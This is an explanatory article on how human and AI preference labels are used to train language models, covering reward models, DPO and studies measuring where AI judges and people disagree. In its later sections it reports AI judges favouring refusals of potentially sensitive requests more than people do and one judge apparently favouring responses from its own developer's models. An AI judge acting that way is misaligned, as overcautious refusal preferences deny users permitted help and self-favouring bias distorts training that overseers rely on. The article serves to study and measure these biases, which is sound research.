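# Human and AI preference labels in model training, and the effect of the gap between them

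## What are human and AI preference labels, and how does a model learn from them?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge considered better. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a vast body of writing, and then to imitate examples of good answers. Developers next train them on preference labels, which carry information that is hard to write down as a rule, such as which answer is clearer or safer.

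Training on labels from people is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now get many of their labels from AI judges instead, which are language models prompted or trained to compare responses. Training on these labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). AI judges and people often make the same choice, but on some kinds of response they differ in a consistent direction.

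### Labelling one pair

Each example in this training is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two candidate responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) includes one whose prompt is a Reddit post. The writer adopted two kittens that turned out to have a parasite, and asks whether the adoption agency owes a refund. One candidate summary mentions the agency's disclaimer about vet bills and adds that the kittens were diagnosed with Giardia. The other has only two short sentences, one on the parasite and one on the owner's question about reimbursement. Lee and colleagues class the Giardia detail as made up, so careful readers could prefer either the fuller summary, despite the false detail, or the shorter one without it.

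A human labeller reads the prompt and both responses and follows written instructions, which can run to many pages of priorities and edge cases. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the usual rating scales. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no tie option. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary label before training, so a slight preference and a strong one produce the same label. The label also means only that the labeller preferred one response to the other, and both may be wrong.

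An AI judge gets much the same material in a text prompt. The prompt that Lee and colleagues used opens with instructions, which in the fuller version define a good summary by its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Worked examples may come next, followed by the post, the two summaries and the words "Preferred Summary=". The judge, a language model, then assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including "1" and "2", which stand for the two summaries. If "1" gets 0.60 and "2" gets 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, rescaling the two to add up to one gives 0.75 for the first summary and 0.25 for the second.

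The order of the summaries can affect that result, so Lee and colleagues ran the judge on both orders and averaged the two probabilities. If the fuller summary gets 0.75 when it comes first and 0.65 when it comes second, its final probability is 0.70. Averaging matters most when the judge is a small model. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 picked the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, while the smallest did so on 56%.

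Many AI judges now write out their reasoning before they choose, which makes their token probabilities harder to interpret. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found in *Constitutional AI* that the reasoning usually settles on one option, so the token probabilities land close to 0 or 1 and no longer express doubt. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead run the judge several times and estimate its probability as the share of comparisons that a response wins.

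The kitten pair shows why one run can mislead. When the judge always took the most probable next token, its reasoning favoured the fuller summary. With random sampling, its reasoning favoured the barer summary and wrongly attributed to it the Giardia detail, which appears only in the fuller one. But averaging over several runs doesn't always produce better labels. On summaries, a single run using the most probable tokens matched the human label 78.0% of the time, while an average over sixteen randomly sampled runs matched it 72.8% of the time.

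### From labels to a trained model

To learn from comparisons, developers need an assumption that links them to a score for each response. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is a score, or reward, for response y to prompt x. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*.

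A reward model is a network that supplies these scores. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to reduce the following loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The symbol y⁺ stands for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. If the reward model scores the chosen summary 0.85 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is −log 0.70, or about 0.36. If it scores the chosen summary 0.85 lower, the loss is −log 0.30, or about 1.20, and training corrects the model more strongly.

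An AI judge's probability can be used in the loss as a soft label. If the label is 0.70 for the fuller summary, training adds 70% of the loss for "fuller summary chosen" to 30% of the loss for "other summary chosen". The total is smallest when the reward model also predicts 0.70, which corresponds to a score difference of log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Rounding the label up to 1 removes that minimum, so the loss keeps falling as the fuller summary's score rises further above the other's. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from rounded ones when their judge answered without reasoning. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were overconfident, so they clamped them to between 40% and 60%.

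The next step trains the policy, which is the language model that developers want to improve. They look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy generates. Training starts from the reference model π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange text that is unlike the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores too highly.

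This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy is therefore proportional to the reference model times exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference model writes the two kitten summaries equally often and the reward model puts the fuller one 0.85 ahead. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes the fuller summary about 2.3 times as often as the other, which reproduces the judge's odds of 70 to 30. With β = 0.1 the ratio is e^8.5, or roughly 4,900 to one. A small β lets the policy move far on the strength of a modest preference.

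Values of β are not always comparable between papers. Lee and colleagues multiply the penalty by β and the reward by 1 − β, so their setting of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.053 in the formula above.

The exact solution is hard to use as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this that also does without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

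r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

The loss uses only probabilities that the two language models can compute. When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5, about 0.69. Each update then makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The update is larger on pairs where the policy's implied score is still higher for the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues saw the language model degenerate under a simpler version without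 this weighting.

If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, DPO and optimizing against a learned reward model have the same optimal policy. Neither formula depends on who supplied the labels, so a developer can replace human labels with AI labels without changing the rest of the procedure.

### Why developers turned to AI labels

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF. They wanted supervision to keep up as models became more capable, and they wanted to change training goals without collecting new human labels. Their judge chose the less harmful of two responses based on a short written principle, and they trained on these choices along with human labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues later compared RLAIF directly with RLHF.

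The most obvious attraction of AI labels is their low cost. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than one cent. The difference was already about tenfold in 2023, when Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06, including a second query with the order of the responses reversed. Their estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

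Human labels are also slow to arrive. Lambert writes that under a contract of around $500,000, a data company might deliver labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and much of the early data may be unusable. He adds that buyers have to book mathematics or coding work weeks ahead. With an AI judge, a developer can rewrite the instructions and relabel the whole dataset without a new contract.

AI labels saved money before they became consistent. Lambert considers GPT-3.5-generation models too unreliable to supervise training data, and says models became dependable judges with GPT-4 and its successors. He says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback "became the default" after some early debate over whether it worked well, although developers still buy human labels.

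### Three senses of the human–AI gap

The phrase "human–AI gap" can refer to three different quantities.

On a single pair of responses, the gap is a disagreement between the human label and the AI label. For example, a person picks the less detailed kitten summary and the AI judge picks the more detailed one.

**Across many pairs**, the gap is a difference in preference probability. Let z be a prompt and its two responses in a fixed order. Let p(z) be the share of people who would prefer the first response, and q(z) the judge's probability of preferring it. The gap is q(z) − p(z). If 55% of people would choose the fuller kitten summary and the judge's probability is 0.70, the gap on that pair is 0.15. Xia and colleagues likewise define the bias of AI feedback as any difference between the judge's probability and the human one.

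The gap **in the trained models** is a difference in behaviour. To find it, a developer trains one copy of a model on human labels and another on AI labels, then compares their responses.

The gap between human and AI labels can be small by one measure and large by another. Suppose a random person and the judge each favour the first response with probability 0.6. The gap in probability is zero, but a label from one person and a label from one run of the judge will differ 48% of the time. If p(z) is 0.55 and q(z) is 0.95, the majority of people and the judge both favour the first response, but the gap in probability is 0.40.

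The sign of q(z) − p(z) flips when the two responses are swapped, so the average over pairs in random order is near zero however large the individual gaps are. The average is informative when the responses are ordered within each pair by some feature, such as length. If the longer response always comes first, a positive average means that the judge favours longer responses more than people do.

That example shows systematic bias, a difference between labels that depends on a feature of the responses. A teacher who gives long essays higher marks than equally good short ones is also systematically biased. Noise is label error that does not depend on the responses' features, such as when someone means to click the left-hand response but clicks the right-hand one. A considered minority opinion is not noise, because the 45% who would choose the barer summary are not making a mistake.

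As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Lambert also lists biases in human preference data, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to judge answers by their opening words.

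## How is the gap between human and AI labels measured, and how large is it?

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of preference pairs on which the human and AI labels match. The rates in this section range from 51%, about chance, to 92%. Much of that spread comes from which pairs the researchers chose, how they prompted the AI judge and how they handled ties.

### Agreement rates

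The best-known figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which six chatbots answered the 80 two-part questions of a benchmark called MT-Bench. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers. The researchers defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81%.

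Both figures leave out ties. When a tie counts as a third possible verdict, they fall to 66% and 63%. Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-4 on both orders of each pair and recorded a tie if its verdict changed, so leaving out ties also removes the pairs on which the judge contradicted itself. Removing them makes weak judges look better. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, GPT-3.5 agreed with users 83% of the time without ties, four points less than GPT-4. With ties, GPT-3.5 agreed 54% of the time and GPT-4 agreed 64% of the time.

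The agreement rate depends just as much on which pairs are compared. GPT-4 and people agreed on around 70% of untied comparisons when the two chatbots were about equally good, and on nearly all when one was much better. Developers often draw both responses in a training pair from the same model, so a rate from a benchmark that mixes strong and weak chatbots probably overstates agreement on training data.

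Agreement also varies with the task and with how the judge gives its verdict. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, used two methods to compare AI judges with existing human labels on 1,000 response pairs for each of three tasks. In one, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and the higher score won. In the other, the judge saw both responses and chose one, and the researchers averaged agreement over the two orders in which the responses were shown.

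| Judge | Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Separate scores | 76% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | Direct choice | 73% | 74% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Separate scores | 79% | 74% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Direct choice | 73% | 68% | 60% |
| Qwen2-72B | Separate scores | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Qwen2-72B | Direct choice | 71% | 71% | 67% |
| Mistral 8x7B | Separate scores | 76% | 72% | 72% |
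| Mistral 8x7B | Direct choice | 68% | 69% | 51% |

The best figure for summaries is close to the 78% that Lee and colleagues found. On harmlessness, changing only the method shifts GPT-4's agreement with people by 23 points, so an agreement rate describes a judge together with its prompt. Llama-3 has no harmlessness figure because its safety training led it to return too many invalid verdicts. The judges in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may do better.

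Agreement tends to be higher when the question has a right answer. In *GuessArena* (2025), a test of specialist knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4o matched human labels on 92% of 1,200 items, and every other judge matched them on more than 86%. Those rates are weak evidence of agreement on preference pairs, where people can reasonably disagree.

### Why agreement between people is a poor ceiling

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, so the human agreement rate is not an upper limit for a judge. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the first response in every pair. Two randomly chosen people agree when both choose the first response or both choose the second, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, which is 12 points higher.

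A judge can also match the human agreement rate while often disagreeing with the majority. Suppose that, on the same pairs, the judge picks the majority's choice 80% of the time and the minority's choice 20% of the time. Its agreement with a random person is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is again 68%. This measure doesn't distinguish the judge from a person, even though the judge goes against the majority on a fifth of the pairs, and those pairs could all be of one kind.

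The same reasoning applies to GPT-4's 85% agreement with people. If people had split in the same proportion on every MT-Bench pair, their 81% agreement with each other would imply a split of about 89 to 11. A judge that always sided with the majority would then have scored 89%, and GPT-4's 85% would mean that it sided with the minority on about 6% of pairs. If people had instead been unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the majority judge would have scored only 81%. The highest possible score is between 81% and 89%, but we can't work out the exact figure from the average rates alone.

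Zheng and colleagues concluded from the result that GPT-4's judgments closely match those of the majority. Their figures are consistent with that but don't establish it. The human rate is also based on only 479 comparisons, so some of the four-point difference could be due to chance.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" describes a test in which people whose choice differed from GPT-4's saw GPT-4's judgment and were asked whether it was reasonable. They said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of the original human labels may have been hasty, but GPT-4's explanations may also have been persuasive whether or not they were right. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities.

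### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who flip coins agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement rate. C is the agreement rate we would expect if both raters kept their usual mix of labels but chose independently. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and chance-level agreement gives κ = 0. If each rater picks the first response half the time, C is 0.5, so 70% agreement gives κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4.

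For preference pairs in random order and without ties, chance agreement C is close to 0.5, so κ is about twice the agreement rate minus one and adds no information. It becomes useful when the number of options changes or when one label is much more common than the others. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement rate of 85% without ties gives a κ of about 0.70 if chance agreement is 50%, and its 66% with ties gives about 0.49 if chance agreement is 33%. If a person and an AI judge each call 90% of responses safe, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an agreement rate of 85% gives a κ of only 0.17.

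*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used kappa (κ) to compare 54 language models with human experts. The models and people scored each answer against a reference answer, rather than choosing between two responses. They gave 0 for a failure, 0.5 for a partial answer and 1 for a full one. Three people scored each of 1,994 answers, and the average κ between two people was 0.801.

The researchers began with correlation, which measures whether a judge's scores rise and fall with the average human score. They kept the 36 judges with a correlation of at least 0.80. A judge that is consistently too harsh can still pass this step, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. In their example, a judge that scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a κ of 0.45.

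Next came a test of human-likeness. Han and colleagues put each judge in a group with the three people and calculated κ for every pair of raters. They then computed

z = (judge's average κ with people − average κ between people) / standard deviation of κ between people

A judge counts as human-like if z lies between −1 and 1. Of the 36 judges, 23 met this criterion, with κ from 0.753 to 0.806. Another four had z above 1 and κ from 0.804 to 0.813, so they agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. GPT-5-chat did not meet the criterion, with a κ of 0.72, but the much smaller Qwen3-30B did, with 0.78.

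Han and colleagues call the four high scorers "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than people or miss nuances that people notice. The majority example shows that neither has to be true, because a judge that stays close to the consensus will agree with individuals more than those individuals agree with each other, even if it is no more perceptive.

The κ values are a better guide than the pass mark because the standard deviation in the test comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of people. If the three pairs happen to agree to almost the same degree, the standard deviation is tiny and even a good judge can fail. The baseline is also unclear. One judge with a κ of 0.785 has a z of +0.14, so the human average in that calculation must be lower than the headline 0.801.

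### Calibration

Agreement and kappa use only the judge's final choice, so they treat a probability of 0.51 the same as 0.99. Calibration uses the probability. A judge is calibrated to human preferences if, among the pairs where it gives the first response a probability of 0.8, people choose the first response about 80% of the time. To check this, researchers group pairs by the judge's probability and compare the average probability in each group with the share of human labels that favor the first response. One human label per pair is enough, because each group pools many pairs.

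Pooling can also hide large errors. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response on half of the pairs, and 30% prefer it on the other half. A judge that predicts 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, because the average share is 60%, but it is off by 30 points on every pair.

The result also depends on what counts as the right answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item on which people split 60 to 40. A model that chooses the majority's label with 100% confidence has no calibration error if that label counts as the right answer, but its confidence is 40 points too high as an estimate of the share of people who would choose the label.

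Measuring the gap in preference probability on a pair requires several human labels for it. Ni and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people compare the same chatbot responses. They had language models predict the proportion of people who would choose a given label, then averaged the absolute difference between the predicted and actual proportions. This tests how well a model predicts the split in people's labels, rather than how closely its own verdicts match theirs.

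They did poorly by that standard. On 1,000 random pairs, the best setting missed the human proportion by 23 percentage points on average. On 200 pairs where people were closely divided, with at least a third choosing the less popular option, the best setting missed by 18 points. Answering "50%" every time would have missed by at most 17 points on those pairs.

The models were also bad at predicting which pairs people disagree on. If a share p of people choose a response, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), which is largest at an even split. The highest correlation between predicted and actual variance on the random pairs was only 0.23. Ni and colleagues ran the same tests on hate speech and emotion labels. Across all the datasets, on items where people were closely divided, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers beat chat models in only 18% of matched comparisons.

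### Modelling the difference

A judge's probabilities can differ from people's because the judge is too confident, or because it gives different weight to some feature of the responses. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a statistical model called Bridge to separate these causes. It assumes that each pair has a hidden human score h, which is positive when people tend to prefer the second response. The judge's score s is a distorted version of it:

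s = b·h + γ·x

x is a list of differences between the two responses, such as how much longer the second one is, and γ holds one number for each difference. As in the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the second response with probability σ(h), and the judge prefers it with probability σ(s). Maia Polo and colleagues write β for b, but this β is unrelated to the one that keeps a policy close to the reference model.

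The judge's probabilities are more extreme than people's if b is greater than 1, and less extreme if b is below 1. A negative γ for length means that people favour longer responses more than the judge does, and a positive γ means the opposite. The sign of γ doesn't show whether the judge itself favours longer responses. When γ is negative, for example, both could favour them, but people more strongly.

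Nobody can observe h, which makes the equation look impossible to fit. The way round this is what Maia Polo and colleagues call the logit trick. The judge's probability q already determines its score, because s = log(q / (1 − q)). Rearranging the equation gives

h = (s − γ·x) / b

The probability that a person prefers the second response is then a logistic function of a quantity that depends only on s and x, which are both known. An ordinary logistic regression with human labels as the outcome can therefore estimate b and γ, and one label per pair is enough. When the data include ties, the method adds cut-off points between the three verdicts and finds the scores that best reproduce the judge's three probabilities.

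For example, a judge with b = 1 and γ = −0.54 for length might give the second response a 0.70 probability of being preferred when it is one standard deviation longer than the first. The judge's score is 0.85, so the estimated human score is 0.85 + 0.54 = 1.39. If the responses don't differ in any other feature, the model predicts that 80% of people would prefer the longer one, a gap of 10 percentage points.

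Maia Polo and colleagues decide whether a feature matters by testing whether its γ could be zero. They divide the estimate by its standard error and calculate how often chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero. With dozens of features, some would pass by luck, so they also correct for multiple tests.

They applied the method to six judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, and two models built for judging, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus-v2. One dataset was a sample of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with a user's vote between two responses. The other was BigGen Bench, where people give single responses one of five grades, so x there describes one response instead of a difference. The researchers started with 47 features, merged those that overlapped, and put each on a scale where 1 is one standard deviation. These are the features that passed at the 5%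 level after the correction:

| Dataset | Feature | γ, where significant | Number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Text length | −0.54 to −2.05 | 6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Creativity and engagement | −0.32 to −1.27 | 6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Bold text | +0.25 to +0.77 | 6 |
| BigGen Bench | Text length | −0.39 to −0.83 | 6 |
| BigGen Bench | Positive sentiment | −0.15 to −0.31 | 5 |
| BigGen Bench | Code blocks | +0.14 to +0.22 | 4 |
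| BigGen Bench | Writing quality | −0.22 to −0.38 | 3 |
| BigGen Bench | Structural elements | +0.29 to +0.35 | 3 |
| BigGen Bench | Compound sentiment | +0.13 to +0.27 | 3 |
| BigGen Bench | Causal markers | −0.19 | 1 |
| BigGen Bench | Overall sentiment | +0.24 | 1 |
| BigGen Bench | Character density | +0.20 | 1 |

People gave more weight to length than every AI judge did on both datasets. This is the clearest pattern, and it is surprising because other studies have found that AI judges favour long responses. On Chatbot Arena, people also gave more weight to creativity, while the judges gave more weight to bold text. The sentiment results are harder to interpret because three overlapping measures of tone conflict.

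The sizes of γ can't be compared between judges, because each γ is in the units of that judge's own score. A judge that gives extreme probabilities will tend to have large values. For length, γ is −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano and −0.54 for GPT-4.1, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4.1-nano's length gap is about four times as large. Dividing γ by b would put both on the human scale.

Random error in the judge's scores, which the equation has no term for, may also explain part of the pattern. A noisy judge's score captures only part of what people like, and the regression attributes the rest to any feature that people value. Suppose a judge has no bias about length, one standard deviation of length adds 0.4 to the human score, and half of the variation in the judge's score among responses of equal length is random. The method would still give a γ of about −0.4. Noise could therefore help explain why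 the values for length and creativity are negative for every judge.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested whether the method could recover a bias they had planted. When they lowered a judge's scores in proportion to the amount of bold and italic text, the estimate for that feature moved by exactly the right amount. This is a weak test, because the planted change had the same form as the equation. When they told the judge in its prompt to penalise headers, the estimate for headers was −1.01 with a standard error of 0.71, while the estimate for lists was −3.06. Either the judge also penalised lists, or the method attributed the header penalty to lists. The main results are also correlations, since nobody changed the length of a response while holding everything else fixed.

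Finding such differences takes many human labels. With a tenth of the Chatbot Arena data, or roughly 500 votes, the method detected only 8% of the effects it found in the full set. With half the data, it detected 46%. A smaller sample may also be the only reason that no difference between judges and people was significant on technical prompts. Even on the non-technical prompts, where the authors think the disagreement lies, three of the six judges showed no significant difference after the correction.

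### What one agreement rate hides

Suppose two judges each label 1,000 preference pairs, and each matches the human label on 800 of them. People chose the longer response in half the pairs. In its 200 disagreements, the first judge chose the longer response 100 times and the shorter one 100 times. The second judge chose the longer response in all 200 of its disagreements.

Both judges agree with the human labels on 80% of pairs, with a κ of 0.6. But the first picks the longer response on 50% of pairs, as people do, while the second picks it on 70%. Training on the second judge's labels would consistently push a model towards longer responses, which training on the human labels would not do.

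Researchers can tell the two judges apart without extra labels by counting the disagreements in which each judge chose the longer response and those in which it chose the shorter one. The same method works for refusals, bold text or any other recorded feature, but it can't reveal a bias towards a feature nobody thought to check.

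## On what do AI judges and people disagree?

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) looked for biases that nobody had thought to check, using an algorithm that picks out recurring differences between responses (*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*). They combined three datasets of human choices between chatbot responses: Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena, and PRISM, which has many conversations on values and controversial topics. They removed prompts with a verifiable answer, since correctness would decide most of those choices, and kept 27,734 pairs. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then judged every pair.

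Each AI judge matched the human label on 68% to 71% of pairs, but matched the other judges on about 82%. Either the judges share preferences that people lack, or the human labels contain more random variation.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The method starts by representing each response as an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a list that represents how the two differ. People can't interpret that list directly because each number mixes many aspects of meaning.

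A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates the list as a sum of reusable parts:

difference ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a direction that the network learns from all the pairs, and each a is the strength of that direction in one pair. Training brings the sum as close as possible to the original difference while keeping only about four of the 32 strengths nonzero for each pair. Because each pair uses so few directions, the network does best when each direction captures a common contrast, such as answering a request versus refusing it.

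The directions come without descriptions, so Wedgwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the five pairs in which each direction was strongest and asked it to describe the contrast. GPT-5 mini then read 100 other pairs and picked the response in each that better fitted the description. A description passed if these picks matched the direction's signs more often than chance would explain. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed, compared with four of 32 for principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't limit the number of active parts.

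The last step measures how much each feature affects choices. A logistic regression predicts the choice from the feature's sign and the difference in word count, to estimate how much the feature changes the win rate between responses of equal length. For example, if people choose the response that complies 56% of the time and the one that refuses 44% of the time, the change is 12 points. If the change for a judge is 6 points, the judge and people differ by 6 points on that feature.

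### Refusals, concreteness and OpenAI's responses

These are the main differences that Wedgwood and colleagues describe:

| Feature of the response | Change in win rate, judges compared with people |
|---|---|
| Fulfils a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing | About 4 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5; the other judges are closer to people |
| Fulfils an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing on safety grounds | About 6 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 |
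| Expresses a personal stance without disclaimers about being an AI | Negative only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Focuses on concrete structures and measurable processes, not flexibility or uncertainty | Positive for all three judges, negative for people |
| Talks of personal growth and resilience, not emotions and empathy | Negative for everyone, but at least 7 points lower for the judges |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 favors refusals and disclaimers the most. The judges and people have opposite preferences on concreteness, which is clearer evidence that the judges share a preference than their high agreement with each other is.

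Most of what drives the judges' choices is still unexplained. All 32 features together predicted those choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. A network trained directly to predict the choices from the same embeddings scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of its 32 features had a description that passed the test. The regression adjusts only for length, so when two features often occur together, the estimated effect of each can include the effect of the other.

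GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. This could be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from itself or related models. But the feature for harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, so attitudes to refusal probably explain some of the difference. OpenAI's responses may also have qualities that any AI judge would reward. If Claude and Gemini favoured them by a similar margin, the effect wouldn't be self-preference.

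### Why agreement on Reddit advice was below chance

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on 10,418 pairs of comments from two Reddit forums, one for academics and one for legal advice. Its choices matched those of Reddit users only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. With this many pairs, chance would move the rate by only about half a percentage point, too little to explain the gap. Careless voting can't explain it either, because random errors pull agreement towards 50%.

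Reddit users and GPT-5.1 may have only 30% agreement because they really have opposite tastes, but those tastes would have to reverse the judge's choice on most pairs. Users favoured short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured long, formal ones. Users also seemed to rate automated comments that point to outside resources highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. GPT-5.1 was more cautious on legal questions. For comments that stuck to facts and formal processes instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance equipment, the change in win rate was about 16 points higher with GPT-5.1 than with users.

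Alternatively, the human labels may have been swapped in the analysis. A swap would turn 70% agreement, the rate in the main dataset, into 30%. It would also explain why Reddit users appear to like automated comments and brief answers to legal questions. This is a guess, and Wedgwood and colleagues don't give a cause. Comparing the labels with the original vote counts for a few dozen pairs would show whether this happened. Until somebody does that, the Reddit results are weak evidence about what people prefer, since a swap would reverse every human preference.

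### Length and formatting

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with an AI judge on the same pairs of responses. It used data from MultiPref, in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled each of about 10,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash separately recorded which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as verbosity, or that the trait didn't apply.

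They summarise the link between a trait and the preference labels with a measure called strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait, and κ is Cohen's kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%. Their product, strength, equals the share of all pairs in which the preferred response has more of the trait minus the share in which the rejected response does. One response was more verbose in 96% of the MultiPref pairs, so a strength of 0.30 means that the annotators chose the more verbose response in 63% of all pairs and the less verbose one in 33%.

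The published comparison covers the five traits on which the groups differ most:

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

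GPT-4-Turbo's preferences on verbosity and concision are almost identical to those of non-experts, while experts' preferences differ. Experts and non-experts have nearly the same preference for bold and italics, and GPT-4-Turbo's is stronger. GPT-4-Turbo also has a stronger preference for structured formatting and formal language than every human group.

Measuring by strength makes differences on less common traits look small. The two responses differed in bold or italic text in only 31% of pairs. The figures imply that, within those pairs, GPT-4-Turbo chose the response with more bold or italic text about 84% of the time and people about 76%. For verbosity, the corresponding rates are about 70% for GPT-4-Turbo and 66% for experts.

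Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules than people, and non-experts simpler rules than experts. A judge with less random error would also have higher strengths, because noise pulls every strength towards zero, but the strengths would all be higher in the same proportion. From non-experts to GPT-4-Turbo, the strength for verbosity grows by about 3% and the strength for formal language by more than a third, so GPT-4-Turbo must also weigh the traits differently from non-experts.

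The trait labels also come from AI. In a check of 101 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with two of the researchers 95% of the time on which response was more verbose, and 89% of the time on which had more structured formatting. The labels for formal language are less certain. When the researchers compared responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's as more formal (0.17), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as less formal (−0.26).

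In both these results and Bridge's, AI judges gave more weight to bold text than people did. The results conflict on length, which people weighted more than AI judges did in Bridge's data. The two analyses used different judges and people, and noise may have distorted Bridge's estimates. It is therefore hard to defend a general claim that AI judges are more biased towards length than people are.

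### When the judge is wrong

An AI judge and a person can disagree because the judge is wrong, because the person is wrong, or because they apply different standards. Correlations between response features and choices look much the same in all three cases. If the judge prefers a response with headings, it may be rewarding neatness rather than quality, or the headings may be a real improvement that a hurried reader missed.

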